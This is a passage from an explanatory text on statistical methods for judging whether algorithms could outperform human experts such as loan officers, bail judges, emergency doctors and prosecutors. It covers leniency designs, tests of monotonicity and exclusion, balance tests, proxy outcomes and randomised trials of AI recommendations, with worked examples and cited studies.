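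The three loan officers pass, because both their defaults (60, 112 and 144) and their repaid loans (540, 688 and 756) rise with leniency. The check fails for the lender whose more lenient officer had ten fewer defaults. The slope in that example is −0.1, well within the limits of one point either way, so the test by Frandsen and colleagues could miss this failure.

The test is "sharp", meaning it uses every restriction that the assumptions place on the observed data. In simulations with 20 judges from two groups with different skills, Coulibaly and colleagues detected the violation 73% of the time with 50 cases per judge and 94% with 100. The earlier test never detected it when the researchers allowed effects as large as the full range of the outcome. When they allowed only a sixteenth of that range, the earlier test detected it more often but also raised false alarms in up to 72% of simulations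 where every assumption held.

They then applied both tests to the same Philadelphia bail data. A p-value below 0.05 is conventionally taken as evidence against the assumptions.

| Cases | Sharp test, p-value | Frandsen and colleagues' nonparametric test, p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.821 | 0.056 |
| Aggravated assault | 0.913 | 0.996 |
| Robbery | 0.033 | 1.000 |
| Drug sale | 0.005 | 0.116 |
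| Drug possession | below 0.001 | 0.929 |

The sharp test found violations in both types of drug case but none in the data as a whole, so pooling all cases can hide violations within one type of crime. The result for robbery is weaker because it would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing four types of crime.

Even a sharp test can miss violations of monotonicity, because some produce data that are consistent with it. In the example where compliers default at 20% and defiers at 40%, the more lenient officer has 10 more defaults and 90 more repaid loans. Both numbers rise, as they would under monotonicity, even though a quarter of the officers' disagreements violate it and the estimate is half of what it should be.

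Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest testing average monotonicity instead, because that is the condition the usual estimate needs. Their test uses UJIVE, the jackknife estimator described earlier, to estimate the share of marginal cases with some characteristic, such as a previous conviction. An average of zeros and ones with no negative weights must lie between 0 and 1, so an estimate clearly outside this range is evidence of negative weights, as is a marginal failure rate of −10%. But the test will probably detect only gross violations, because defiers must be both numerous and very different from compliers to push the estimate outside the range.

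Sigstad already knew how often the judges violated monotonicity, so he could check how well several common tests work. He treated each vote as a separate case with its own judge. One test checks whether judges who are strict about some crimes are also strict about others, and both the São Paulo court and the US Supreme Court passed it easily. A stricter version that compares individual pairs of judges found no significant violations after correction for multiple tests.

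He also ran Frandsen and colleagues' test with an invented outcome designed to make violations as harmful as possible, with an effect of +1 in cases that satisfied monotonicity and −1 in cases that violated it. The test still did not detect the violations when he ran it on each panel separately. It did reject when he pooled the panels, but the pooled test needs a further assumption and can reject even when monotonicity holds. Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence that experts share a ranking.

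A failed test is also hard to interpret, because each one tests several assumptions at once. If borrowers approved by two equally lenient officers default at different rates, the officers may rank applicants differently, one may have received riskier applicants, or one may have influenced repayment in some other way, such as by setting a higher interest rate. Coulibaly and colleagues assume random assignment, which rules out riskier applicants as the explanation. The data can't distinguish between the other two, although only a difference in ranking would mean that one officer is better at choosing borrowers.

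### Which comparisons need a shared ranking

The methods in the previous sections differ in how much they depend on monotonicity.

| Method | Monotonicity needed |
|---|---|
| Contraction | None |
| Bounds from an expert's own approval and failure rates | None |
| Extending failure rates to 100% approval | None, but the curve must allow for any link between skill and leniency |
| Marginal failure rate from two experts | Ordinary monotonicity for that pair |
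| Marginal failure rate averaged over many experts | Average monotonicity |
| Marginal failure rate at each level of leniency | Ordinary monotonicity |
| Marginal outcomes for high- and low-scoring cases | Average monotonicity within each group of scores, or the ordinary kind if there are only two experts |

Methods that don't need monotonicity either compare whole sets of decisions or put bounds on what could have happened in the declined cases. The other methods try to isolate the cases on which experts disagree, so they only work if the disagreements run in one direction.

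Researchers can sometimes drop the assumption without losing precision. Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, calculate the best and worst possible results of policies that change experts' decisions, such as an instruction to release more defendants. Their bounds don't require monotonicity, and for an important class of policies, adding it would not make the bounds narrower.

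## Does the expert affect the outcome only through the decision?

Methods that do without monotonicity still depend on exclusion. Write Yᵢ(d, j) for the outcome of case i if the decision is d and expert j handles the case. Exclusion means that for every case i, either decision d, and any two experts j and k:

Yᵢ(d, j) = Yᵢ(d, k)

The test requires that the expert affect the outcome only through the decision. In lending, this means that a borrower who would default on a loan from a strict officer would also default on the same loan from a lenient one. The condition holds automatically for rejected applicants, because nobody can default on a loan they never received. In studies of patents or detention, researchers have to assume it for both possible decisions, because startups refused a patent and jailed defendants also have later outcomes that the expert might influence.

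Experts often do more than approve or decline. Chyn and colleagues give the example of a bail judge who also decides whether a defendant gets a public defender. The Miami judges they studied could change the amount of bail or attach conditions to release. A trial judge influences both the verdict and the sentence. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider exclusion reasonable for patent examiners unless the examiners also do something like advise the firms. A slow examiner might also harm a startup by keeping it waiting, whatever the decision.

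### When the more lenient officer also gives advice

Suppose the middle loan officer helps every borrower to plan repayments, which prevents a fifth of the defaults that would otherwise happen, while the strict officer offers no help. The lender's records are the same as before, with 60 defaults on the strict officer's 600 loans and 112 on the middle officer's 800. If the two officers rank applicants in the same order, the middle officer's loans break down like this:

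| Middle officer's borrowers | Loans | Defaults without advice | Defaults with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict officer would also approve | 600 | 60 | 48 |
| Only the middle officer would approve | 200 | 80 | 64 |
| Total | 800 | 140 | 112 |

The marginal borrowers default at 40% without advice and 32% with it. The usual calculation, (112 − 60) / 200, gives 26%, which is lower than either. The advice also prevented 12 defaults among the 600 safer borrowers, and the calculation wrongly credits these to the 200 marginal ones. In general:

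estimate = marginal failure rate without help − (failures prevented per case) / (difference in approval rates)

In this example, the estimate is 40% − 2.8% / 20% = 26%. The advice lowers the officer's failure rate by only 2.8 percentage points, but dividing by the small difference in leniency makes the estimate 14 points too low. A lender that trusted the 26% might tell the strict officer to make 200 more loans, expecting 52 more defaults but getting 80.

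If the strict officer gives the advice instead, the bias is reversed and the 26% estimate is too high. Without the advice, that officer's borrowers would have had 75 defaults rather than 60, so the correct marginal failure rate would be (112 − 75) / 200, or 18.5%. Harmful side actions, such as charging a higher interest rate, bias the estimate in the opposite direction in each case.

With many experts, side actions cause no bias if they are unrelated to leniency, a condition called average exclusion. The weighted average for all three officers was 27.7%. If only the middle officer gives advice, the correct figure without advice is 29.7%. The error is small because that officer's approval rate is close to the average. If only the lenient officer gives advice, the correct figure is 38%, so the error is larger. Chyn and colleagues consider average exclusion a strong condition that researchers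 must justify case by case. When the records show the side action, researchers can at least check whether lenient experts take it more often.

### Several treatments at once

A researcher who can observe the expert's other actions can also count them as treatments and estimate all the effects together. For example, detention and a public defender make four combinations, since a defendant can get both, either one alone, or neither. This works well if each treatment has the same effect on everybody and the experts differ enough in how often they use each one. If effects differ between people, the estimate for one treatment can include part of the effect of another.

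Bhuller and Sigstad (2022), in *2SLS with Multiple Treatments*, work out when two-stage least squares avoids this. Suppose judges can acquit defendants, convict them without imprisonment, or imprison them, and a researcher wants the effect of conviction separately from that of prison. Compare judges who imprison equally large shares of defendants but convict different shares. Two conditions must hold for each individual defendant:

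- Average conditional monotonicity: the judges who convict more people overall are, on average, at least as likely to convict this defendant.
- No cross effects: those judges are, on average, neither more nor less likely to imprison this defendant.

If either condition fails, the estimated effect of conviction could be negative even when conviction has a positive effect on everybody. Both conditions hold if all judges rank cases in the same order, each judge uses one cut-off for conviction and a higher one for prison, and the judges' conviction and imprisonment rates fall on a straight line when plotted against each other. The conditions can also hold when judges disagree about the ranking in some ways, but the second condition is fragile. In an example with nine judges, changing one judge's verdict on one defendant from acquittal to conviction breaks it. Small violations cause only a small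 bias unless effects differ a lot between people.

Chyn and colleagues illustrate the restrictions with three judges who choose between probation, a fine and community service, with probation as the reference. The second judge may differ from the first only by fining some of the defendants whom the first would put on probation, and the third only by giving some of those defendants community service. So if the first judge would fine a defendant, the other two must do the same. Bhuller and Sigstad present this kind of pattern as both necessary and sufficient, but *Potential weights and implicit causal designs in linear regression* (2024) gives a counterexample to the claim that it is necessary.

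### Separating conviction from prison

*Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism* (Humphries, Ouss and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to 183,381 felony cases in Virginia. About 55% ended in prison or jail, 30% in conviction without incarceration, and 16% in dismissal or acquittal. A study that used only the judges' incarceration rates would mix up the effects of incarceration and conviction, since judges who incarcerate more people may also dismiss fewer cases.

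The researchers therefore estimate the effect of conviction by comparing judges who imprison the same share of defendants but convict different shares. For the effect of prison, they compare judges who dismiss the same share but imprison different shares. The first comparison isolates the effect of conviction only if the judges would imprison the same people. If one judge convicts but does not imprison some defendants whom a colleague would imprison, that judge must imprison others whom the colleague would not, because their imprisonment rates are equal.

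This suggests a test, since judges with equal imprisonment rates should have prisoners with the same characteristics if they imprison the same people. In Virginia, however, among judges with the same imprisonment rate, those who convicted more people had prisoners with a higher predicted risk of reoffending. The difference was statistically clear but small, at about 0.1 percentage points of one-year risk for every 10-point difference in conviction rates.

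Because of this failure, the researchers also used a method that models judges as weighing conviction and prison together. It estimates each judge's two thresholds from the share of cases that end in each outcome, which requires extra assumptions about how unobserved facts vary between cases. The table shows the estimated effects on the chance of a new felony charge, in percentage points.

| Comparison and period | OLS | 2SLS | Joint model |
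|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction instead of dismissal, year 1 | −0.2 | 10.4 | 5.8 |
| Conviction instead of dismissal, years 1–7 | 1.1 | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Prison instead of conviction alone, year 1 | −2.2 | −9.6 | −4.3 |
| Prison instead of conviction alone, years 1–7 | 2.2 | −7.1 | −3.4 |

Plain regression shows almost no effect of conviction on new charges, while both leniency methods give an estimated increase of about 24 percentage points in the chance of a new charge within seven years. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 5 to 43 points for 2SLS and 6 to 45 for the joint model. Prison reduces new charges in the first year, when many of the defendants are locked up, but neither method shows a clear effect after that. Humphries and colleagues suggest that some of the harm other studies attribute to pretrial detention may come from the convictions it leads to.

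The first-year estimates roughly halve under the joint model, and the one for conviction is no longer statistically significant. The researchers had argued that any first-year bias in the 2SLS estimate for conviction would probably make it too low, yet the joint model's estimate is lower still. Chance or differences in the defendants each method covers could explain this, but the discrepancy makes the first-year estimate less certain than the seven-year one.

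### How random is the assignment?

Even if experts affect outcomes only through their decisions, their results can be compared only if they handle similar cases. Humphries and colleagues phoned Virginia's court clerks and learned that one assigned judges by drawing coloured stickers out of a can. Other courts rotated judges, sorted cases by odd and even numbers, or used whichever judge was available. The last method is the least reassuring, because a judge may be unavailable for reasons connected with the cases, such as a long murder trial. The researchers dropped courts where judges specialised or clerks used some other non-random method, and their results changed little depending on which of the remaining methods they included.

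A rota makes experts comparable only with others who could have received the same case. Suppose a lender's city branch has riskier applicants and more lenient officers than its suburban branch. Comparing officers only within each branch prevents the difference in applicants from being mistaken for an effect of leniency. In Miami, a single judge handled the weekday bail hearings and others rotated at weekends, so Chyn and colleagues used only weekend hearings and compared judges within the same court, year and day of the week. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call such variables necessary controls because every analysis must include them. For patents, the necessary controls are the specialist unit and the year. Other facts about a case, such as the number of claims in a patent application, are optional and only make the estimate more precise.

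Formal rules also allow exceptions. ABA (2023), a report from the American Bar Association, notes that US federal courts generally assign judges at random but make exceptions for cases related to earlier or pending ones. It also mentions litigants who choose where to file to get a particular judge. *Random Case Assignment* describes local rules in one federal district that let the chief judge reassign any case if the judges involved agree. If the records show which judge first received each case, researchers can use that judge's leniency and ignore later reassignments. This weakens the link between measured leniency and the decision but keeps the caseloads comparable.

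Some people leave before anyone decides their case. About 30% of Miami defendants posted bail at the police station and never had a hearing. Their departure didn't make the judges' caseloads differ, but the results don't apply to them. Leaving is a bigger problem when people already know who will decide. If risky loan applicants withdraw when they hear that the strict officer has their file, the remaining applicants will be unusually safe and the officer will look like a better judge of borrowers. In Virginia, defendants choose their plea once they have a judge, and about 85% of felony convictions come from guilty pleas. Humphries and colleagues keep these cases and treat plea bargaining as one way judges influence the result.

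Courts do not always assign judges at random, even when they are widely believed to. Researchers found evidence that panels in the US federal courts of appeals were not random, although legal scholars had long assumed they were. The researchers compared a large set of real panels with panels that a computer had drawn at random under simulated versions of the courts' procedures. Courts can have good reasons to depart from random assignment, but doing so can still invalidate a leniency design if it sends different kinds of cases to lenient and strict judges.

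### What balance tests can and can't establish

Researchers usually check random assignment with a balance test, which shows whether facts fixed before assignment differ between experts. In one version, they test whether all the recorded facts about a case jointly predict the assigned expert's leniency. In another, they test whether each fact differs between individual experts. Chyn and colleagues explain that the test based on leniency is better at detecting imbalances that would bias an average over many experts. Testing individual experts can also reveal imbalances unrelated to leniency, which matter for methods that compare particular pairs of experts.

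In a dataset as large as Virginia's, a balance test can detect differences too small to matter much. The joint tests rejected perfect balance for both conviction rates (p < 0.001) and imprisonment rates (p = 0.001), but the imbalances were tiny. Defendants charged with assault went to judges whose imprisonment rates were on average 0.12 percentage points higher, while the charge itself was associated with a 16-point higher chance of imprisonment. The main results were broadly similar when the researchers left out assault cases.

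A small study has the opposite problem, because it can pass the balance test despite an imbalance large enough to distort the result. Suppose 30% of the strict officer's 1,000 applicants and 33% of the middle officer's have missed a payment before. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven, so the officers pass the test. But if the default rate among such applicants is 20 percentage points higher, the gap adds about five defaults to the middle officer's 800 loans. Dividing those five defaults by the 200 marginal loans gives an error of more than two percentage points in the marginal failure rate.

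A large study can pass a balance test and still have a problem, because balance on recorded facts doesn't guarantee balance on unrecorded ones. Bhuller and Sigstad make the same point about randomised trials. If a branch manager sends evasive-sounding callers to the most experienced officer, every fact in the file may still balance. Balance tests also provide no evidence about exclusion. The officer who gives repayment advice would pass if cases were assigned randomly. The joint tests of exclusion and monotonicity could miss the advice too, since defaults and repaid loans both still rise with leniency.

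### Replacing an expert who does more than decide

A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of a decision can measure the effects of anything else the expert does and remove them. But a lender that replaces its loan officers with an AI would lose those other actions along with the officers' decisions.

The AI in the first section approved 750 of the same applicants as the middle officer, and 92 of these borrowers defaulted. The officer had 112 defaults in total, so the AI seemed to do better as long as fewer than 20 of its 50 new borrowers defaulted. But if the officer's advice had prevented a fifth of all defaults, the 750 shared borrowers would have had 115 defaults without it. The AI working alone would then do worse than the officer even if all 50 new borrowers repaid.

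The AI might still be better at choosing borrowers. Without advice, the officer's choices would have led to 140 defaults, so the AI's choices would be safer if fewer than 25 of the 50 defaulted. Part of the officer's low failure rate comes from helping applicants afterwards rather than from skill at ranking them. The lender might do best by letting the AI choose and paying somebody to give the advice. If the officers stay and the AI only makes recommendations, borrowers still get help, as long as seeing the recommendation doesn't change how much help the officers give.

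Contraction has a similar weakness because it starts from the most lenient officer's borrowers. In the earlier example, it left the algorithm with 94 defaults, 18 fewer than the middle officer. If only the lenient officer gave advice, and it prevented a fifth of defaults, the algorithm's selection would have led to about 118 defaults without it, six more than the middle officer. Average exclusion doesn't help here because the comparison depends on two particular officers, whose side actions can't average out.

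Side actions can also make an AI look worse than it is. If the lenient officer charges high interest rates that push some borrowers into default, contraction counts those defaults against the algorithm, even though a lender using the algorithm could charge less. In bail cases, "release" may mean supervised release for one judge and unconditional release for another. Before comparing an algorithm with these judges, a researcher has to specify which kind of release the algorithm would order and check that the recorded outcomes come from defendants released on those terms.

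## Are the experts mistaken, or do they want something else?

An algorithm can beat experts on the recorded outcome because the experts were also pursuing other goals. A judge might accept more missed court dates to prevent more violence, and a lender might accept extra defaults to keep a loyal customer. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoffs bias.

### Two judges with different priorities

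Suppose that 1,000 defendants fall into three groups, and that nobody would commit more than one offence if released.

| Group | Defendants | Would commit a violent offence | Would commit a minor offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 200 | 4 | 76 |
| C | 600 | 6 | 54 |

Two judges know each group's risks exactly, and each jails 200 people. One counts all offences equally and jails group B. The other considers a violent offence ten times as bad as a minor one and jails group A.

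| Judge's priority | Violent offences | Minor offences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All offences count equally | 26 | 74 | 100 |
| Violence is ten times as bad | 10 | 130 | 140 |

An algorithm trained to predict any new offence would also jail group B. At the same approval rate, it would have 40 fewer failures than the judge who worries most about violence, and would look more skilled. But it would allow 16 more violent offences. Anyone who considers a violent offence more than 3.5 times as bad as a minor one should prefer that judge's decisions.

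Kleinberg and colleagues reply that their simulated gains held for every category of crime and came with smaller racial gaps. If an algorithm reduces both violent and minor offences without jailing more people, no way of weighing the two against each other can justify the judges' choices. But judges may also care about things that nobody recorded, such as whether a defendant would lose a job or leave children without a carer.

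### When can a researcher prove a mistake?

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, shows what a researcher must assume before calling an expert's decisions mistaken. His model assumes that a judge knows everything in the file, may also have private information of any quality, estimates risk accurately from both, and picks the decision with the lower expected loss. If a missed court date is a loss of 1 and jailing someone who would have appeared is a loss of w, the judge jails anyone whose risk is above w / (1 + w), by the same reasoning as in the earlier model of a bail judge.

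Rambachan says that a judge makes systematic prediction mistakes if no combination of permitted preferences and private information could explain the recorded decisions. A researcher can rarely show this without further assumptions.

A judge's apparent mistakes could have two other explanations. First, the judge's preferences might depend on everything in the file. A judge who releases people with a long history of missed court dates and jails people with clean records may just have a different risk cut-off for each type of defendant. Such preferences can explain any pattern of decisions, provided that the jailed defendants of each type could be at least as risky as the released ones. Second, we don't observe whether jailed defendants would have missed court if released, so those outcomes might take any value. Perhaps the judge has perfect private information and every jailed defendant would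 have missed court, which no record could contradict.

To detect mistakes, the researcher has to make assumptions about both the judge's preferences and the missing outcomes. The researcher assumes that only certain recorded facts, such as race and age, can affect the judge's preferences, and that the rest matter only as evidence of risk. The researcher also limits how risky the jailed defendants could have been, for instance by using outcomes from comparable cases that more lenient judges decided.

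Suppose a judge sees defendants of the same race and age. The judge releases 500 who have often missed court before, and 200 of them miss it again. The judge also jails 100 with clean records, and other judges' results imply that at most 30 of them would have missed court. The releases make sense only if the cut-off is at least 40%, which means w is at least two thirds. The jailings make sense only if the cut-off is at most 30%, which means w is at most three sevenths, so no value of w explains both.

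In general, let g stand for the facts that may affect preferences, and x and x′ for any two sets of other recorded facts. Let U(g, x′) be the highest failure rate that the evidence allows among jailed defendants with facts g and x′. The judge's decisions are consistent with accurate predictions only if

P(Y\*=1 | D=1, g, x) ≤ U(g, x′)

for every g, x and x′. In words, among defendants whom the judge has no reason to value differently, no released group may fail more often than any jailed group could have. Rambachan proves that this condition is also sufficient. If it holds everywhere, some preferences and private information would explain all of the judge's decisions.

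The judge's private information can't account for a violation, because the released defendants' outcomes already reflect whatever the judge noticed. If the judge had correctly spotted the reliable people among those with bad records, fewer than 40% of the ones released would have missed court. Jailing 100 of these released defendants at random and releasing the 100 people with clean records instead would prevent at least ten missed court dates on average. The argument also holds without monotonicity.

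### New York's busiest judges

*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied this test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, at least 5,000 each. Even a simple yes-or-no coding of the recorded facts produced 134,062 combinations with about four cases each, too few to compare them all. The researchers instead sorted defendants into ten levels of predicted risk, using a machine-learning model trained on defendants whom other judges had released. The table shows how many of the 25 judges failed the test under different assumptions about their preferences.

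| Facts that may affect preferences | Judges who failed | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

The main result, that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes, is therefore based on five of 25 judges. The last row has the highest rates, even though allowing preferences to depend on more facts should make decisions easier to justify. This can happen because the researchers rebuilt the risk levels for each version of the test.

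The largest violations all involved defendants in the two safest or two riskiest levels. When the researchers tested only the six levels in between, every judge passed. The judges who failed reacted too little to the difference between very safe and very risky defendants. If the researchers allowed judges' preferences to depend on race and age, they would have to set aside about 31% of the median failing judge's decisions to justify the rest.

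Rambachan and Ludwig stress that they are jointly testing the judges' predictions and their own assumptions about the judges' preferences. They worry about family circumstances that come up in court but don't appear in the data. A defendant who looks after small children may find it harder to get to court, and a judge may be especially reluctant to jail a parent. Releasing that defendant could then look like a misjudgment even if the judge did it deliberately.

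They also ran the test with missed court dates, non-violent re-arrests and violent re-arrests as separate outcomes, and again at least 20% of judges failed. This only partly answers the objection that some judges care more about violence. In the set-up that Rambachan (2022) describes in an earlier draft, the weights on wrongly releasing and wrongly jailing someone add up to the same total for every outcome, so the inequality adds the risks of the different outcomes together. The judge in the earlier example jailed group A, with a combined risk of 20%, and released group B, with a combined risk of 40%, and would therefore fail the test despite knowing every risk exactly.

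### Automating only some of the decisions

Rambachan then estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who had failed the test. Replacing their decisions only for the safest and riskiest defendants, where the mistakes occurred, did at least as well as the judges, and up to 20% better, under every weighting of missed court dates against jailings that he tried. Replacing all of their decisions had mixed results, and did up to 25% worse under some weightings. Rambachan and Ludwig found no gain, or a loss, from full replacement when they gave needless jailing a weight between 0.3 and 0.8.

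These percentages compare the worst results that the data allow, so a 25% loss doesn't mean that the algorithm would do worse. Still, the pattern makes sense if judges have useful private information about defendants of middling risk, whose files give little guidance. An algorithm that took over every decision would correct the judges' errors at the extremes but lose that information.

### Testing for heart attacks

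Emergency doctors make a similar choice when they decide whether to test a patient for a blocked coronary artery. Testing corresponds to approval because only a test shows whether there is a blockage, but doctors should test the riskiest patients rather than the safest. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large, highly ranked hospital between 2010 and 2015. They trained an algorithm on 16,405 facts available at the start of each visit to predict whether a test would lead to treatment.

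Doctors tested many patients who were very unlikely to benefit. The share of tested patients who went on to treatment ranged from 1% in the lowest tenth of predicted risk to 55% in the highest. The average cost of testing looks reasonable at $89,714 per year of life saved, but it was $1,352,466 in the lowest fifth of predicted risk. A hospital that refused to pay more than $150,000 per year of life saved would drop 62% of all tests.

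The algorithm also flagged many high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested. Its predictions alone couldn't show that the doctors were wrong, because the doctors had seen electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, which the algorithm lacked. When the researchers added ECGs for the patients who had them, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, including all of the highest-risk untested ones. The doctors did have useful extra information, and the original algorithm had overestimated the risk for patients they chose not to test.

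Researchers can still learn something about the missing outcome for untested patients, which they can't do for jailed defendants. A patient with an undetected blockage may soon suffer a heart attack, a dangerous heart rhythm or death. Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test when the risk of such events within 30 days exceeds 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all untested patients. It was 15.6% in the highest-risk group, which made up 0.15% of untested patients, and 6.8% in the next-highest group.

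Doctors seem to have overlooked the risk, rather than recognising it and deciding that these patients were too frail for treatment. If they had recognised it, they would at least have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless and helps with other decisions about care. Yet 27.4% of untested patients in the highest quarter of predicted risk never had one. Of these, 4.3% suffered an adverse event within 30 days, still more than double the guideline threshold.

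The researchers also used differences in leniency between shifts, since some shifts test more readily than others and a patient's arrival time determines which staff are on duty. Patients who arrived during high-testing shifts did no better on average. But among patients with high predicted risk, more testing reduced deaths over the following year by 34.7%, and heart attacks and dangerous rhythms by 41.9%. Shifts that test more might also treat high-risk patients better in other ways, which would violate the exclusion assumption that shifts affect outcomes only through testing.

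Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that incentives can't easily explain why doctors test too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. A doctor paid for each test would lower the threshold for testing everybody, which leads only to over-testing. A doctor who makes both errors must be ranking patients wrongly, at least if a year of life is worth the same for every patient. They found that doctors gave too much weight to chest pain, which fits the stereotype of a heart attack, and used too simple a model of risk. Pressing doctors who test a lot to behave like those who test little would therefore cut useful tests along with wasteful ones.

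### Doctors below the algorithm's curve

*Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compares individual doctors with an algorithm, using data from a national programme of free pre-pregnancy check-ups in China. The data include doctors' predictions of whether a couple faced a high risk of an abnormal birth, and how the pregnancies turned out.

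The researchers describe each doctor by two rates. The true positive rate is the share of bad outcomes that the doctor predicted, and the false positive rate is the share of good outcomes for which the doctor raised a false alarm. An algorithm has a pair of rates for each cut-off, and these pairs form its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If a doctor's pair lies below the curve, the algorithm can use some cut-off to predict more bad outcomes with no more false alarms.

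Comparing the algorithm with the average doctor can be misleading. Suppose one cautious doctor predicts 80% of bad outcomes and raises false alarms in 50% of good ones, while a less cautious doctor has rates of 40% and 10%. Both pairs lie on the algorithm's curve, so neither doctor is worse than the algorithm. They average a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 30%. But because the curve bends above the straight line between the two doctors, the algorithm might reach 66% at that false positive rate. It would appear better than the doctors only because they disagree about how cautious to be.

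Feng and colleagues therefore tested each doctor separately and allowed for chance, since the median doctor had only about 400 diagnoses. The algorithm outperformed 46.1% of doctors at a 95% level of credibility. The share was 51.2% among doctors who had worked only in township clinics and 39.8% among those who had worked only in county hospitals. The researchers then replaced the weaker doctors with the algorithm on a separate set of cases, which raised the overall true positive rate by 46.6% and cut the false positive rate by 10.1%.

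The test assumes that each doctor uses one cut-off for all patients. A doctor who is deliberately more cautious with some couples than with others can fall below the curve without predicting badly, just as the average of two doctors can. Rambachan's test allows such differences, as long as the researcher can name the facts they depend on. A good warning may also look like a false alarm if the couple acts on it and has a healthy baby.

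### Asking prosecutors what they believe

Researchers can also measure experts' beliefs directly. In *Prediction Errors, Incarceration, and Violent Crime*, Harrington, Murdock and Shaffer (2026) surveyed North Carolina prosecutors about how often different kinds of defendants are re-arrested for violence. They linked the answers to the prosecutors' cases, which offices had assigned quasi-randomly. The sample was 162 prosecutors and 104,039 cases, according to a pre-publication abstract.

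The prosecutors underestimated how much violent re-arrest declines with age and overestimated how much it rises with a longer criminal record. In a 2023 draft, Harrington and colleagues report that prosecutors expected re-arrest to fall by 2.4% per year of age, about half the true rate. They expected it to rise by 9.3% for each point on the state's criminal-record scale, but the true increase was 2.4%. More experienced prosecutors were no more accurate, perhaps because prosecutors rarely learn what happens to defendants later.

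These errors affected real decisions, as prosecutors who put more faith than their colleagues in criminal records also sent relatively more people with long records to prison. The main worry is that prosecutors might report a high risk for a group because they want to punish it. The researchers found no clear link between prosecutors' beliefs and their politics, race or gender, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out other differences in values.

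More accurate prosecutors imprisoned fewer people, and fewer of their defendants were re-arrested for violent crimes. In the draft, replacing a prosecutor from the least accurate fifth with one from the most accurate fifth would reduce violent re-arrests by 8.5% and imprisonment by 5.4%. Different priorities also mattered. Correcting prosecutors' errors about criminal records would narrow the gap in imprisonment between people with the longest and shortest records by only 1.9 percentage points, and prosecutors would still imprison people with long records more often. The study compares prosecutors with each other, so it shows that better predictions could help, but not that an algorithm should make the decision.

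### When the recorded outcome is a proxy

Experts and algorithms may both target an outcome that the data measure badly. For example, courts want to prevent crimes but record arrests. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) discusses how such proxies can differ from the outcome that matters.

Errors in a proxy can favour an algorithm trained to predict it. Suppose that 500 defendants come from a heavily policed area and 500 from a lightly policed one. In the heavily policed area, 100 would offend if released and police would arrest 80 of them. In the lightly policed area, 150 would offend and police would arrest 60. The court can jail 100 people, and neither the judge nor the algorithm can tell people from the same area apart. A judge who knows each area's true risk would choose 100 people from the lightly policed area, while an algorithm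 trained on arrests would choose 100 from the heavily policed one.

| Who chooses | Released people who offend | Released people whom police arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 220 | 128 |
| Algorithm | 230 | 124 |

A researcher who counts arrests would conclude that the algorithm is better, even though it leads to ten more offences. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because every judge's results contain the same error. A larger sample doesn't correct it either. If police caught the same share of offenders in both areas, the algorithm would also choose people from the lightly policed area. A proxy that misses more cases in some groups than in others is therefore a bigger problem than one that misses many cases evenly.

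The same error can make an expert seem mistaken. The judge in this example would violate Rambachan's inequality if the researcher used arrests, because the people jailed had a lower arrest rate than some of those released. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted re-arrests as well as missed court dates, the share of judges who failed their test rose from 20% to at least 64%. Uneven policing could explain some of that increase. Courts record missed court dates directly, so the 20% figure is less exposed to this problem.

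The decision can also change how well the proxy works. Guerdan and colleagues re-analysed data on a programme of extra medical care, where an algorithm had used patients' costs as a proxy for their medical need. Costs wrongly indicated high need for 37% of low-need patients overall, but for 64% of those enrolled. They missed 38% of high-need patients overall, but 13% of those enrolled. Closer supervision probably led to more spending on enrolled patients, whatever their need. If a new algorithm enrolled different people, the errors in the cost data would change too.

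Researchers can reduce the risk by checking the algorithm against outcomes that are harder to distort. Harrington and colleagues compared their re-arrest data with violence inside prisons and with victims' reports, and found a similar decline with age. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained their algorithm mainly to predict treatment after a test. Treatment depends partly on doctors' habits, but they also looked at deaths, which the hospital's data took from Social Security records. Those records cover patients whether or not a doctor tested them.

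## What does a randomised trial add?

A lender can run a randomised trial to find out how well its loan officers would decide with an AI's help. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe a design in which a human still makes every decision, so courts and hospitals can use it even where nobody would let an AI decide. The AI makes a recommendation for every case, and chance determines whether the human sees it. The person whose case it is doesn't know whether the human saw the recommendation.

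A randomised trial guarantees comparable caseloads, which researchers otherwise have to infer from a rota. It also replaces the usual exclusion assumption with a narrower one, that showing the recommendation affects the outcome only through the decision. A judge might violate this assumption by telling defendants that a computer had rated them as dangerous, since the news could change how they behave. The trial doesn't require monotonicity, so the recommendation can lead an officer to approve some applicants they would have refused and refuse others they would have approved.

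### An exact difference between two unknown costs

Suppose the lender splits 2,000 applications at random, and the officers see the AI's recommendation for half of them.

| Per 1,000 applications | Approved | Defaults | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 800 | 112 | 688 |
| Officers with the AI | 830 | 122 | 708 |

With the AI, the officers made 20 more good loans and had 10 more defaults. Both halves contain about the same number of people who would repay, so 20 more good loans means 20 fewer wrong refusals. If 820 of every 1,000 applicants would repay, wrong refusals fell from 132 to 112. If only 750 would, they fell from 62 to 42. The lender doesn't know how many would repay, but the difference is 20 in both cases.

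If a default costs 1 and a wrong refusal costs w, the AI changes the cost of errors by 10 − 20w per 1,000 applications. The recommendations are therefore worth showing if a wrong refusal costs more than half as much as a default. In general, with Z=1 for cases where the human sees the recommendation and Z=0 for the others, the change in cost is:

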